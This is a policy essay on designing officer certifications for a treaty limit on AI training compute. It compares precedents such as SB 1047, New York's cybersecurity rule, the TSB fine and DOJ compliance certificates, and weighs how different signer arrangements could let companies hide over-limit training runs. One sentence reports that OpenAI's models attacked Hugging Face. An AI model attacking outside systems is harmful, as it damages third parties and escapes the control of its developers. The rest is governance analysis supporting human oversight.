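An AI law could adapt the health-care resolution. The independent directors would adopt it, and the chair, or another independent director where the chair is a manager, would certify it:

1. The independent directors met at least four times this year to review the controls on training.
2. At each meeting they questioned the people who tested the controls, without the chief executive present.
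3. They read the attached list of reports and every written objection they received from staff.
4. They concluded that the controls work, or they explain here why they could not.

An outside chair is much better placed to sign this than a statement about training compute. The chair would know from experience whether the meetings took place and who attended. A prosecutor could check the answers against calendars, minutes and other directors' memories. The conclusion about controls is an opinion, so the law should punish it only if the signer didn't believe it. The board-level committee that developers promised in the Joint Commitment could do much of the work needed to support the statement.

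As with any certification of a process, all four statements could be true while the company hides a run on an undeclared cluster. The resolution therefore can't replace the chief executive's certification of the facts, but it could make a false one easier to prosecute. In the earlier example, the only witnesses against the chief executive were two subordinates with plea bargains to protect. If the independent directors had also asked about unlisted runs, and their minutes had recorded the chief executive's denial, jurors could have compared that denial with the company's records and heard from several outsiders who were in the room.

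## The chief compute or infrastructure officer as signer

Independent directors can ask about unlisted training runs, but the chief compute officer's staff keep the logs that would reveal them. They can add up the chip-hours used on every company cluster for the officer without asking the research teams, who might want to hide a run. A run of 10^26 operations, which took about 69 million chip-hours in the earlier example, would be hard to miss in a monthly summary of chip use, even under a code name.

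The officer may also be able to stop a run, because cluster administrators usually work for this officer and can cancel a job the same day. A chief executive who wanted to cancel it would probably have to go through the same people.

A prosecutor would also have an easier case against a compute chief than against a chief executive, who can claim, as Richard Scrushy did, that subordinates hid the truth. A compute chief would find it harder to say that about a run in their own department's log, especially if a monthly summary sent to them listed it.

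### Where the compute chief's knowledge and power run out

The chief compute officer may know how many chip-hours a job used without knowing what the job was for. If two large jobs trained the same model, their combined compute could exceed the agreement's limit, but the log might not show that the jobs were related. The officer would have to ask the research team, which may have a strong incentive to answer dishonestly.

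The compute chief may also find it hard to refuse a run, because the person who wants it may be their boss and because their job includes keeping very expensive chips busy. At the price Anthropic pays SpaceX for Colossus 1, a week of idle chips would waste about $290 million. An officer who took chips away from a doubtful run might have to justify that cost to the executives who had asked for the run.

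Turnover in the post can also be quick, as it was at OpenAI in 2026. A law could require departing officers to certify the period up to their last day, so that their successors don't have to vouch for it. The national authority would then learn of each departure promptly and could question the officer while they still remembered events well.

### SB 1047 and the chief technology officer

The closest AI precedent is California's SB 1047, which would have required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign a yearly document on compliance. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, as well as some models built from them. At Anthropic, the chief technology officer's duties include compute, so the signer could have been the person in charge of the chips.

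The signer stayed the same as SB 1047 moved through the California legislature, but the penalty for lying changed. Under the March 2024 version, developers had to decide before training whether they could reasonably rule out certain dangerous capabilities. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) says they would certify that decision under penalty of perjury, but it does not mention perjury in connection with the yearly certification. By June 5, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) put the yearly certification under penalty of perjury as well.

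Under the June version, a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements. A treaty law could give signers a similar period to correct a certificate.

Perjury requires a deliberate lie, but critics in the technology industry warned that the bill could send developers to prison for misjudging their models. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, said opponents had misrepresented the provision. He still replaced the criminal penalty with civil ones in August 2024, saying they would deter lying well enough.

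The version that the California Legislature passed at the end of August called the document a statement of compliance. The statement had to describe how the signing officer verified compliance, including the materials they reviewed and the tests behind the statement, and give contact details for any outsiders they relied on. A treaty law should copy this requirement because an authority could check these details immediately. If a compute chief wrote that they had compared the list of runs with the logs of nine clusters, an inspector could ask to see all nine comparisons.

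The penalties in the final bill were a poorer example to follow. For a first violation, the state attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or $10 million for a model whose training compute cost $100 million. But this penalty applied only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. It was also aimed at the developer, and the bill set no separate penalty for an officer who signed a false statement.

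The timing would not suit a treaty either, because a forbidden model would already exist by the time the first statement was due. That statement was due up to 30 days after the developer began using the model for something other than training, testing or legal compliance.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings. He did not object to the signature requirement, so the veto is not evidence against making a technology chief sign.

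### What later state laws ask for

California's next AI safety law, SB 53, passed in 2025 and took a lighter approach. The requirements listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) include publishing a safety framework and reporting on new models and serious incidents. The list names no officer who must sign. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill.

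*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, explains that the law trusts companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check it. Under this approach the company makes the claims, and no individual has to vouch for them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its section *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires large developers to file a statement listing their offices, major owners and three contacts. The main contact answers the government's questions but does not vouch for the company. A developer can be fined $1,000 for each day it leaves false information uncorrected.

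The section does not name a signing officer, but it lets a state office decide the statement's form. That office opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the portal requires a login, so the public can't see whether the form asks for a signature.

An earlier text of the RAISE Act came closer to naming someone by requiring each developer's safety protocol to designate a senior officer responsible for compliance, according to Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). But an officer can be responsible for compliance for years without ever certifying it in a statement that a prosecutor could test.

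Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028. These audits would give a signer useful evidence, but they are a separate check from an officer's signature.

### Two signatures under New York's cybersecurity rule

New York's cybersecurity regulation for banks and insurers, 23 NYCRR 500, has required a yearly certification since 2018. At first, the board chair or another senior officer could sign. The law firm Patterson Belknap notes that "senior officer" covered people responsible for management, operations, security, information systems, compliance or risk. A company could therefore choose an executive who knew little about its security.

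The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) ended that choice. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer (CISO) must now both sign, under the wording reproduced in myctrl.tools' *500.17(b)(2)*. The CISO is in charge of protecting the company's computer systems. If a company has no CISO, the senior officer responsible for its cybersecurity program signs in the CISO's place.

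Like a CISO, a compute chief knows the technical records and usually ranks below the chief executive. Under the New York rule, a company can't file a valid certification if its CISO refuses to sign. The chief executive could dismiss the CISO, but would then need a replacement willing to sign.

At small companies, one person may hold both jobs. Big I New York's *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, written for insurance agencies, tells such a person to sign in both places, so the second signature adds nothing. An AI law should require two different people to sign, which a company that can afford 100,000 chips could easily arrange.

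A company that can't honestly certify compliance files an acknowledgment of noncompliance instead. It must identify the requirements it did not meet, describe the failures, and either give a timetable for fixing them or confirm that it has fixed them. The same two people sign. A CISO who finds a serious problem therefore has something truthful to sign, whereas an executive who knows that a Sarbanes-Oxley report is false can only correct it or refuse to certify it. Companies must keep the documents supporting either form for five years.

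An AI version would need one change: the word "material" could apply to the statement about controls but not to the one about models. The New York certification covers "material" compliance, and JD Supra reports that a company that has broken the rules may still be able to file it. This is sensible for a long list of security measures, some of them minor. It would suit a limit on training poorly, because a developer could argue that 1.05 × 10^26 operations was close enough to 10^26.

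A developer that admitted exceeding the limit would also be confessing to the central offense. Few developers would do so unless the law treated a prompt admission much more leniently than a violation that inspectors discovered.

The regulator does act on false certifications. In April 2021 it announced a $3 million settlement with National Securities Corporation, which held a New York insurance license. The company had certified compliance for 2019 although it had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The regulator also found that the company had failed to report two security breaches as required. The settlement penalized the company but not whoever had signed the certification. As in most of the SEC's cases, the false certification was one charge among several. The case predates the two-signature rule, so it can't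 show whether a CISO's signature would have made a difference.

### How much checking a regulator expected at TSB

A compute chief who rents chips has to rely partly on what cloud providers report. A British banking case suggests how closely a technology executive should check a supplier's assurances. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's banking supervisor, fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620. Under British rules that assign responsibilities to named senior managers, he had answered for the bank's technology and its main technology supplier.

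The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) describes what went wrong. TSB had about 5.2 million customers and still used the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds. Its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, wanted to move it to a version of Sabadell's platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, known as SABIS, were to build and run the platform with 85 subcontractors. Before joining TSB, Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company.

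On April 5, 2018, SABIS sent Abarca a letter saying it was confident that the platform was ready. The letter noted that some tests were unfinished and referred to assurances that SABIS had received, or expected to receive, from four critical subcontractors. Abarca then told the board, in a single paragraph of a 972-page memo recommending the move, that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied he could rely on its letter. The memo did not include the letter.

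TSB switched systems over the weekend of April 20 to 22. Online, mobile and telephone banking all had failures, and there was disruption at all 550 branches. Some problems lasted for months.

The authority fined Abarca for failing to take reasonable steps, not for lying. It found that SABIS's letter was partly made up of good intentions and expectations rather than facts about completed work. The subcontractors' assurances contained caveats, and Abarca had not checked whether SABIS had examined them critically. TSB had already had trouble with a few services it moved to the new platform, but Abarca had not ensured that TSB formally reassessed SABIS afterward. According to a Bank of England news release, he also gave too little thought to whether to investigate further before reassuring the board.

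TSB had procedures for overseeing the project. Outside consultants had written more than 40 reports on it, and each senior executive had to answer a set of questions and store the supporting evidence in a shared archive. The weakness was in a part of the work that TSB could see only through its supplier, SABIS. In October 2017, six months before the switch, a report to the board had warned that TSB still could not understand its full exposure to risks from SABIS and its subcontractors.

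The case is a limited precedent. Abarca settled, which cut his fine by 30%, so no tribunal tested the findings. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* points out that the findings concerned Abarca's own assurance to the board. They left open whether a senior manager could be liable for subordinates' failings. The case therefore supports penalizing a compute chief who passes on a provider's figures without checking them, but not one who checked carefully but was still deceived by staff.

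### Checking a cloud provider's figures

Suppose a developer trains one model on rented chips. In December the cloud provider writes that it expects the developer's total use for the year to be 60 million chip-hours. At the speed and utilization used earlier, that is about 8.6 × 10^25 operations, within the limit. In a footnote, the provider adds that the figure excludes one building, which another company runs for it. The compute chief copies the total into the certificate and signs.

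In January the provider reports that the missing building supplied another 12 million chip-hours. These add 1.7 × 10^25 operations and bring the model's total to about 1.04 × 10^26, so the certificate is false. If the compute chief believed the first figure, they probably committed no crime under the false statements law. But they were clearly at fault by the standard applied to Abarca, because the letter included an expected figure and a warning that it was incomplete.

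| What the regulator criticized at TSB | What a compute chief should do |
|---|---|
| The supplier's letter contained expectations | Accept only final counts for a period that has ended |
| Nobody at TSB checked how the supplier had treated its subcontractors' caveats | Get figures for every building, including those that other companies run, and resolve every exclusion |
| TSB did not formally reassess the supplier after earlier problems | Review the provider's counting method after any corrected bill or missing log |
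| The board never received the supplier's letter | File the provider's letter with the certificate |

The developer would also have a check that TSB lacked. Its own scheduler log should show how many chip-hours its jobs used, even in buildings it doesn't own. In this example the log would show 72 million, and the gap of 12 million would reveal the problem before anyone signed. The comparison works only if the developer makes its own count. If its software imports the provider's usage data, any error in that data will appear in both figures, and comparing them won't reveal it.

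Signers at companies that own their chips need to take the same care. SABIS belonged to the same group as TSB, but the Prudential Regulation Authority said a careful assessment was still needed. At Google, a signer from the AI research side would depend on the company's infrastructure division much as Abarca depended on SABIS, and should not accept the division's total merely because it came from colleagues.

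SB 1047 would have given signers and inspectors a second source of evidence. Each time a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, the cluster's operator would have had to assess whether the customer intended to train one. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's training promptly.

But these duties applied only to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, which would take 100,000 chips like those in the earlier examples. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would have been exempt, although at 40% utilization it could reach 10^26 operations in about 290 days. A treaty law should set the threshold for providers much lower. Otherwise, a developer could rent several smaller clusters, and its compute chief would have no outside figures to check against.

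## A treaty compliance officer as signer

Checking every provider's figures against the company's own logs could take a compute chief most of the year. For a treaty compliance officer, such work would be nearly the whole job. The officer would gather the records of large training runs, add up the compute used for each model, search for undeclared clusters and prepare the developer's declaration. The same person might therefore seem a natural choice to sign the certificate.

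A treaty compliance officer's role differs from those of the general counsel and the internal auditor. The general counsel is the company's chief lawyer and would defend the company if a prosecutor challenged the certificate. Much of what staff tell a company's lawyers is confidential, so a general counsel who signed might have to choose between protecting the company's secrets and answering an inspector's questions. An internal auditor tests systems that other people run. The treaty compliance officer would run the system that counts compute, so an internal auditor should test it before anyone certifies that the controls work.

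A treaty compliance officer is an employee whose signature commits the company and whom the company can dismiss. An inspector placed in the company by an outside body doesn't speak for the company. The commodity trader Glencore had to accept two such outsiders, one in the United States and one abroad, when it pleaded guilty in an American bribery case in 2022, according to K&L Gates' *What the C Suite and Board Should Know* (2022).

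### Time, expertise and distance

An officer with no other duties can make checks that a chief executive would have to skip. In the earlier example, a developer with 100,000 chips could complete about 125 runs of 10^25 operations a year, or two to three a week. It could complete ten times as many runs of 10^24 operations, or about five every working day. A small team could look into all of them, and would then notice most attempts to build a large model in stages too small to appear on the sample certificate's list.

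Experience also helps in this work. Someone who has read the logs for three years knows which teams lend each other chips, what their code names mean, and what reinforcement learning looks like in the records. When internal auditors find a way to get an unlisted run past the controls, someone has to fix the weakness and check that the fix works, and none of the other three candidates has the time.

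The treaty compliance officer would also be under less pressure than the chief executive or the compute chief to train better models, because nobody would praise this officer for a new model or complain to them about idle chips. Owning company shares could still give the officer a financial interest in better models, so a law could require the company to pay the officer only in salary, at a level that the independent directors set.

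### Responsibility without power

An officer can have time, expertise and distance and still be unable to stop a run or find out what it was for. Suppose the treaty compliance officer notices a job of 12 million chip-hours under an unfamiliar name. The head of research says it was an existing model answering customers' questions. The officer isn't allowed to read the job's script, so they accept the answer and sign the certification. In fact, the job was reinforcement learning that took a model over the limit.

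The usual objection to making a compliance officer sign is that it gives the company a convenient scapegoat. After a violation, the company can dismiss the officer and announce that it has dealt with the problem, and a prosecutor who can't prove who ordered the prohibited run may be tempted to charge the officer who signed.

The second danger, which may be worse for the treaty, is that a developer can exceed the limit and file a false certificate without anyone being guilty of lying to the government. The false statements law punishes only knowing lies, so the officer in this example committed no crime, and the chief executive signed nothing. A company that expected this result would appoint an honest officer and tell them as little as possible.

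One remedy is to make it a crime to lie to the treaty compliance officer about a training run, with the same penalty as for lying to the national authority. The head of research would then be the obvious defendant. The other remedy is to give the officer enough power that they don't have to rely on the head of research's word.

### The Justice Department's compliance certificates

American prosecutors have tried to strengthen compliance officers by having them sign certifications. On March 22, 2022, Kenneth Polite, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said he had asked his team to consider requiring two officers of any company that settles a criminal case, the chief executive and the chief compliance officer, to sign a certification when the settlement ended. Both would certify that the company's compliance program was "reasonably designed and implemented to detect and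 prevent violations of the law" and was working effectively (quoted in Torres Trade Law, *Empowered or Exposed?*, 2022).

Two months later, the Glencore agreements became the first to include the requirement. They resolved allegations of foreign bribery and market manipulation for $1.1 billion. The CEO and chief compliance officer both had to sign 30 days before the plea agreement expired, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals Requirement for CEOs and CCOs to Provide Compliance Program Certifications* (2022).

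According to Mondaq's *Belt and Suspenders*, the signers had to certify that they were familiar with the company's compliance obligations, that the compliance program met nine requirements in the agreement, and that it was a reasonable way to catch and stop breaches of the relevant law in every part of the business. A knowing and willful misstatement would violate the same federal law that would apply to a false AI certificate. Perkins Coie adds that the form counted as a record under an obstruction of justice law, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

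Glencore's compliance officer could sign these statements truthfully even if a trader in a distant office was paying bribes, as long as the compliance program was sound. Their wording would suit the sample certificate's statement about controls, but not its statements about runs, models and clusters, which are false if a single important item is missing.

K&L Gates reports that compliance officers worried the policy would turn the company's liability into their own. Critics also argued that the risk would discourage people from taking the job. Law360 (2022) disagreed, arguing that such certifications were not new and that their benefits far outweighed the risks if companies prepared them as rigorously as other certifications.

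The Department said it wanted to help compliance officers. The head of its foreign bribery unit said the certificates were "not meant to be a gotcha game", according to Covington. Crowell & Moring's *Empowering Chief Compliance Officers?* reports that Polite had said the requirement would help ensure that compliance officers received all the relevant information. He had been chief compliance officer of a Fortune 500 company. Polite (2022), in *Kenneth Polite Jr. keynote address at Compliance Week 2022*, called that job perhaps harder than being a prosecutor or a defense attorney.

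BakerHostetler's *DOJ Corporate Compliance Certifications Appear to Be Here to Stay* quotes another official, a deputy chief, who less gently called the certificates tools for holding individuals "accountable for their role in corporate wrongdoing". The two explanations are hard to separate. A compliance officer who must sign can tell a reluctant colleague, "I could go to prison if you leave this out," and the request carries weight only because the threat is real.

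The Department's reply is convincing on how signing helps an officer get information, because it gives the officer a good reason to ask questions. It is less convincing on power, because having to sign doesn't by itself let the officer stop a deal. The deputy chief seemed to recognize this, and said the Department might urge a company with a weak compliance leader to give that role more authority. An AI law should grant that authority before the first certificate is due, since waiting until a developer gets into trouble would be too late for a treaty.

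The Glencore certificate did protect the compliance officer in one respect, because the chief executive had to sign too. New York's cybersecurity rule also requires the chief executive to co-sign, whereas under FINRA's Rule 3130 only the chief executive signs, after meeting the compliance officer.

The Department included the requirement again in 2022, in an agreement with the Brazilian airline GOL. It is uncertain whether prosecutors still ask for such certificates in late 2026. The Department's explanations of the policy date from 2022, and the duty to sign comes from individual settlements, so new leaders could drop it without changing any law. The Glencore and GOL agreements are therefore more useful as examples of wording than as proof of a settled practice.

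### The empowered official in arms export law

American arms export rules come closer to giving a signer power. A company that wants to export military equipment applies to the State Department for a license, and an employee called an empowered official signs the application. Section 120.67 of the rules defines who qualifies.

The official must work for the company in a position with authority over policy or management. The company must authorize them in writing to sign, and they must understand the export laws and the penalties for breaking them, as the older wording that Chan Robles reproduces spells out. In the text that CustomsMobile checked in February 2026, the official must also have independent authority to do three things:

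1. Inquire into any aspect of a proposed export.
2. Verify that the transaction is legal and the information in the application is accurate.
3. Refuse to sign "without prejudice or other adverse recourse".

The right to refuse is effective because the official exercises it before the goods ship. If nobody signs, the company can't apply for the license it needs to ship them legally, so an executive who wants the deal has to answer the official's questions first. A treaty compliance officer who refuses to sign a yearly certificate in January is too late to block a training run that finished the previous June.

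The export rule has weaknesses that an AI law should avoid. Its definition of an empowered official sets no penalty for a company that punishes its official for refusing to sign. Such a company would arguably no longer have an empowered official, so nobody could sign its applications, but the official would have to find someone willing to make that argument. The company also chooses the official, and if one refuses to sign, it may authorize a more agreeable colleague to sign as well. An AI law could allow only one treaty compliance officer at a time, with a deputy identified by name to the national authority.

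### Conditions for an independent officer

Each part of the export rule suggests a condition that a developer should meet before its treaty compliance officer may sign.

| Feature of the export rule | Condition for a treaty compliance officer | How the national authority could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Inquire into any aspect of the export | Direct access to scheduler logs, job scripts, experiment trackers and cloud invoices | Pick a large job and watch the officer trace it to a model |
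| Verify legality and accuracy | Technical staff, a protected budget and the right to question cloud providers | Compare the officer's total with a provider's own count |
| No license without a signature | Power to hold a run until the officer has answers | Have the officer hold a small job without warning |
| Refuse without adverse recourse | Dismissal only by the independent directors, with reasons sent to the authority | Interview every officer who leaves |
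| Written authority to sign | A letter of appointment that guarantees a direct line to the board and the authority | Ask when the officer last used each line, and whether anyone else had to approve it |

The officer should be able to open the logs and scripts without asking the team concerned, which might otherwise have time to tidy them.

The power to hold a run is the most valuable condition and the one a developer would resist most. It could be limited to a pause of up to 72 hours, after which the run would resume from its last checkpoint unless the chief executive or the national authority stopped it for good. The chief executive could end the hold early only in writing, with copies to the independent directors and the authority. The chief executive could therefore still overrule the officer, but could no longer claim not to have known about the run.

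The developer could use the chips for other jobs during a hold, so the hold would mainly delay one model. An officer who held runs carelessly would soon lose the board's confidence, and the law could allow only one hold per run unless new evidence appeared.

Developers can already stop some work quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes its safeguards from training to release. These include a mechanism that halts a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Halting output would stop reinforcement learning, which depends on it, but not necessarily every kind of training. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had announced a tool called Control Room, which its *Safety* news page describes as a way to "track and stop AI workloads". In 35 seconds,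 100,000 chips perform about 1.4 × 10^21 operations, a tiny fraction of any limit discussed here. Speed is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle, and a treaty law would mainly need to settle who may give the order.

The officer most needs direct access to the board and the national authority when the chief executive is the problem. The officer should meet the independent directors without managers present, and should be able to send the authority a log or a question without a lawyer's approval. Other staff also need a way to raise concerns without going through the officer, in case the officer is careless or complicit.

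### Safety officers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic comes closest to having such an officer. In its first safety policy, in 2023, the company promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that later versions retained this commitment. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 makes this officer responsible for carrying it out. The officer approves relevant decisions about developing and releasing models, reviews major contracts, receives reports of violations and checks whether the work has enough resources.

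Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release plans can go ahead. They then send the decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

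This gives the officer a real share of power, but the policy doesn't specify who appoints or can remove them, or what happens if the chief executive disagrees with them. The policy is also about the danger a model poses, and it gives the officer no specific duty to add up training compute. Anthropic handles complaints about the officer well, with two rules that a treaty law could copy. Staff can report a violation to at least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a report about the officer's own conduct must go to at least one board member.

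The choice of person matters as much as the duties. When Anthropic updated the policy in 2024, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, took the role, according to AI Productivity. A founder is hard to ignore and understands how the models are trained. But a chief science officer also wants the next model to succeed, which makes him less independent.

OpenAI's closest equivalent to a treaty compliance officer is a committee, the Safety Advisory Group. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews tests of a model's dangerous capabilities, judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the members for one-year terms and makes the final decision. That person can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".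 The board can reverse that person's decisions.

OpenAI also has a chief compliance officer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's and the European Union's AI laws, lists that officer separately from the general counsel and the head of preparedness. All three may propose changes to the framework. The right to propose changes doesn't include the power to stop training, but a chief compliance officer might be a natural choice for treaty duties.

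These arrangements may not last, because an officer whose powers come only from a company policy can lose them when the company rewrites it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the *Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

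Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, says the least. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) promises legal, compliance and safety reviews and says responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", but names no officer or committee. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this part of the framework "thin". Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) says that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases and that a separate council on advanced AI includes senior managers and Alphabet directors.

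| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest role | Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group | Launch Review forum |
| What it decides | Approves risk reports and related plans jointly with the chief executive | Recommends safeguards and next steps | Approves model releases |
| Who appoints it | Policy doesn't say | Chief executive or a designee | Framework doesn't say |
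| Who can overrule it | Policy sets no rule for a disagreement with the chief executive | Chief executive or a designee; the board can reverse that decision | Framework doesn't say |

A release forum would act too late for a treaty that limits training. Anthropic's officer could act earlier and would need the fewest new powers, mainly access to the chip records and protection from dismissal. OpenAI's group would need a larger change, since the executive they advise appoints them each year. None of the three policies explicitly protects people in these roles from removal after an unwelcome decision.

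### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how protection from dismissal could matter. The company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

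The researchers dispute that account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate its models' attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter, addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, also said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

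The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company needs rules about secrets, and a researcher with good intentions can break them. A company can also apply those rules more strictly to people who cause it trouble. Outsiders can't tell which happened without seeing what the researchers sent, to whom, and what they had permission to share.

A treaty compliance officer's job would be to send sensitive information to outsiders, including the size of unreleased models and the location of clusters. If the developer alone could decide that a message had revealed too much, it could dismiss an honest officer for a reason that nobody outside could check. Banning retaliation for safety concerns would not help much, because the developer would say, as OpenAI did, that safety concerns had nothing to do with the dismissal.

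The law should therefore state in advance what the officer may share. It should let the officer send the national authority anything through a secure channel, including trade secrets. It should also let the officer share information with outside evaluators whom the developer or the authority has engaged, within written limits that both sides sign. The developer could still dismiss an officer who gave a log to a journalist or a competitor.

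But an officer whom nobody could remove might be incompetent or sell the company's secrets. The developer should be able to suspend the officer on full pay at once and cut off their access, while the deputy takes over with the same powers. The independent directors would then have 30 days to prove their case to a judge or another neutral person, who could see the confidential messages. If a similar process had covered the three researchers, a neutral person could have confirmed OpenAI's account without publishing its secrets, or given the researchers their jobs back.

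## One signer, joint signers or a signer for each domain

Even a treaty compliance officer with all these protections would share the work with others. The compute chief's staff would still keep the logs, the research heads would know which computing jobs produced which model, and the chief executive would make the final decisions. A law could require several of these people to sign, in one of four arrangements.

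With a sole signature, one officer certifies everything. With a joint signature, two or more officers each certify the whole statement, as the chief executive and finance chief do under Sarbanes-Oxley. With a split signature, each officer certifies only their own domain, such as one department or one cluster. With sub-certification, subordinates first sign internal statements, which a senior officer relies on when signing the official certification.

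A sole signature makes it clear who is to blame for a false certificate. The national authority knows whom to question, and the signer can't say that checking was a colleague's job. With joint signers, the second may notice a run that the first missed, and a company that wants to lie needs two dishonest officers instead of one. Splitting the signature by domain means that each statement is made by someone who knows the facts. The head of a data center, for example, can honestly vouch for the chips there and for little else. Sub-certification is meant to combine the benefits of sole and split signatures. The people who know the facts write them down, and the officer at the top stays answerable for them.

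### One model on two clusters

Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations on its own cluster, then moves it to a rented cluster for another 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is 20% over the sample certificate's limit. The chief compute officer is responsible for the company's own cluster, and a vice president for rented ones. The research team renames the model when moving it, so neither officer's records connect the two training runs.

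With a split signature, two officers each certify that no model exceeded 10^26 operations in their own domain. Both certifications can be true even if a model's operations across the two domains add up to more than 10^26, so the developer can break the treaty's central limit without anyone signing a false statement.

With sub-certification, the same two officers send the same two statements to the chief executive, who signs the sample certificate. The certificate's statement about models is false because it covers the whole company. But the chief executive has two written assurances that no model went over the limit, which would make a good defense. The outcome depends on what the officers must report on the internal forms. If they must report only whether any model exceeded 10^26 operations, both truthfully answer no. If they must report each model's compute and the checkpoint from which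 it started, the chief executive's staff can see that the rented job began with the company's own model, add the two compute figures, and find that the total is over the limit.

A chief executive who signs alone, without those internal statements, could make the same mistake, but would be the only person responsible for the addition. If the chief executive and the compute chief sign jointly, both vouch for the total, so both have a reason to ask whether the model was trained anywhere else.

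| Design | Who vouches for the model's total | Is the certificate false? | Who answers for the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole signature | The signer | Yes | The signer |
| Joint signature | Every signer | Yes | All of them, though each may blame the others |
| Split signature | Nobody | No | Nobody |
| Sub-certification | The official signer | Yes | The official signer, who can point to two true internal statements |

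An honest signer has not committed the crime of lying to the government in any of the four cases, but in three of them someone could face a civil penalty for careless certification. A false certificate also gives inspectors a specific statement to disprove.

Someone has to certify both that the total is added correctly and that no domain is missing from it. Suppose the rented cluster in the example had contributed only 2 × 10^25 operations, and an officer correctly added the two figures and certified 9 × 10^25. Suppose also that a partner company had lent the research team a third cluster, which supplied another 3 × 10^25. If that cluster belonged to no officer's domain and nobody reported it, the true total would again be 1.2 × 10^26.

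The sample certificate's statements about models and clusters cover both points. A law could safely assign each statement to a different officer, as long as that officer certified all of it. The gap arises when a law or a company's lawyers divide a single statement by building or department.

### When each signer relies on the other

Joint signers can also leave compliance unchecked if each assumes that the other has checked it. Economists call this free-riding, and *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom 1982) explained why a team has trouble preventing it on its own. In the model, as described in *Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004), each member chooses how much effort to make, and a rule divides the team's income. Members can see the team's total output but not how hard each of them works.

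To work as hard as the team needs, each member would have to gain a full dollar for every extra dollar their effort brings in. That is impossible when two or more members divide the team's income among themselves, because their shares of each extra dollar must add up to one dollar. Four equal partners get 25 cents each and work too little. Holmstrom's solution is to have an outsider, called the principal, run a scheme in which the payments don't add up to the team's income. For example, the principal could withhold everyone's pay if the team falls short.

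Dividing a penalty among joint signers can leave each with too little reason to check the declaration. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a declaration omits a training run, and the fine for an omission is $2 million, so the expected fine is $200,000. A thorough check costs a signer $50,000 worth of time and finds 80% of omissions. For a sole signer, the check reduces the expected fine by $160,000, so it is worth making. If four signers share the fine equally, the check saves each of them only $40,000, so none of them makes it.

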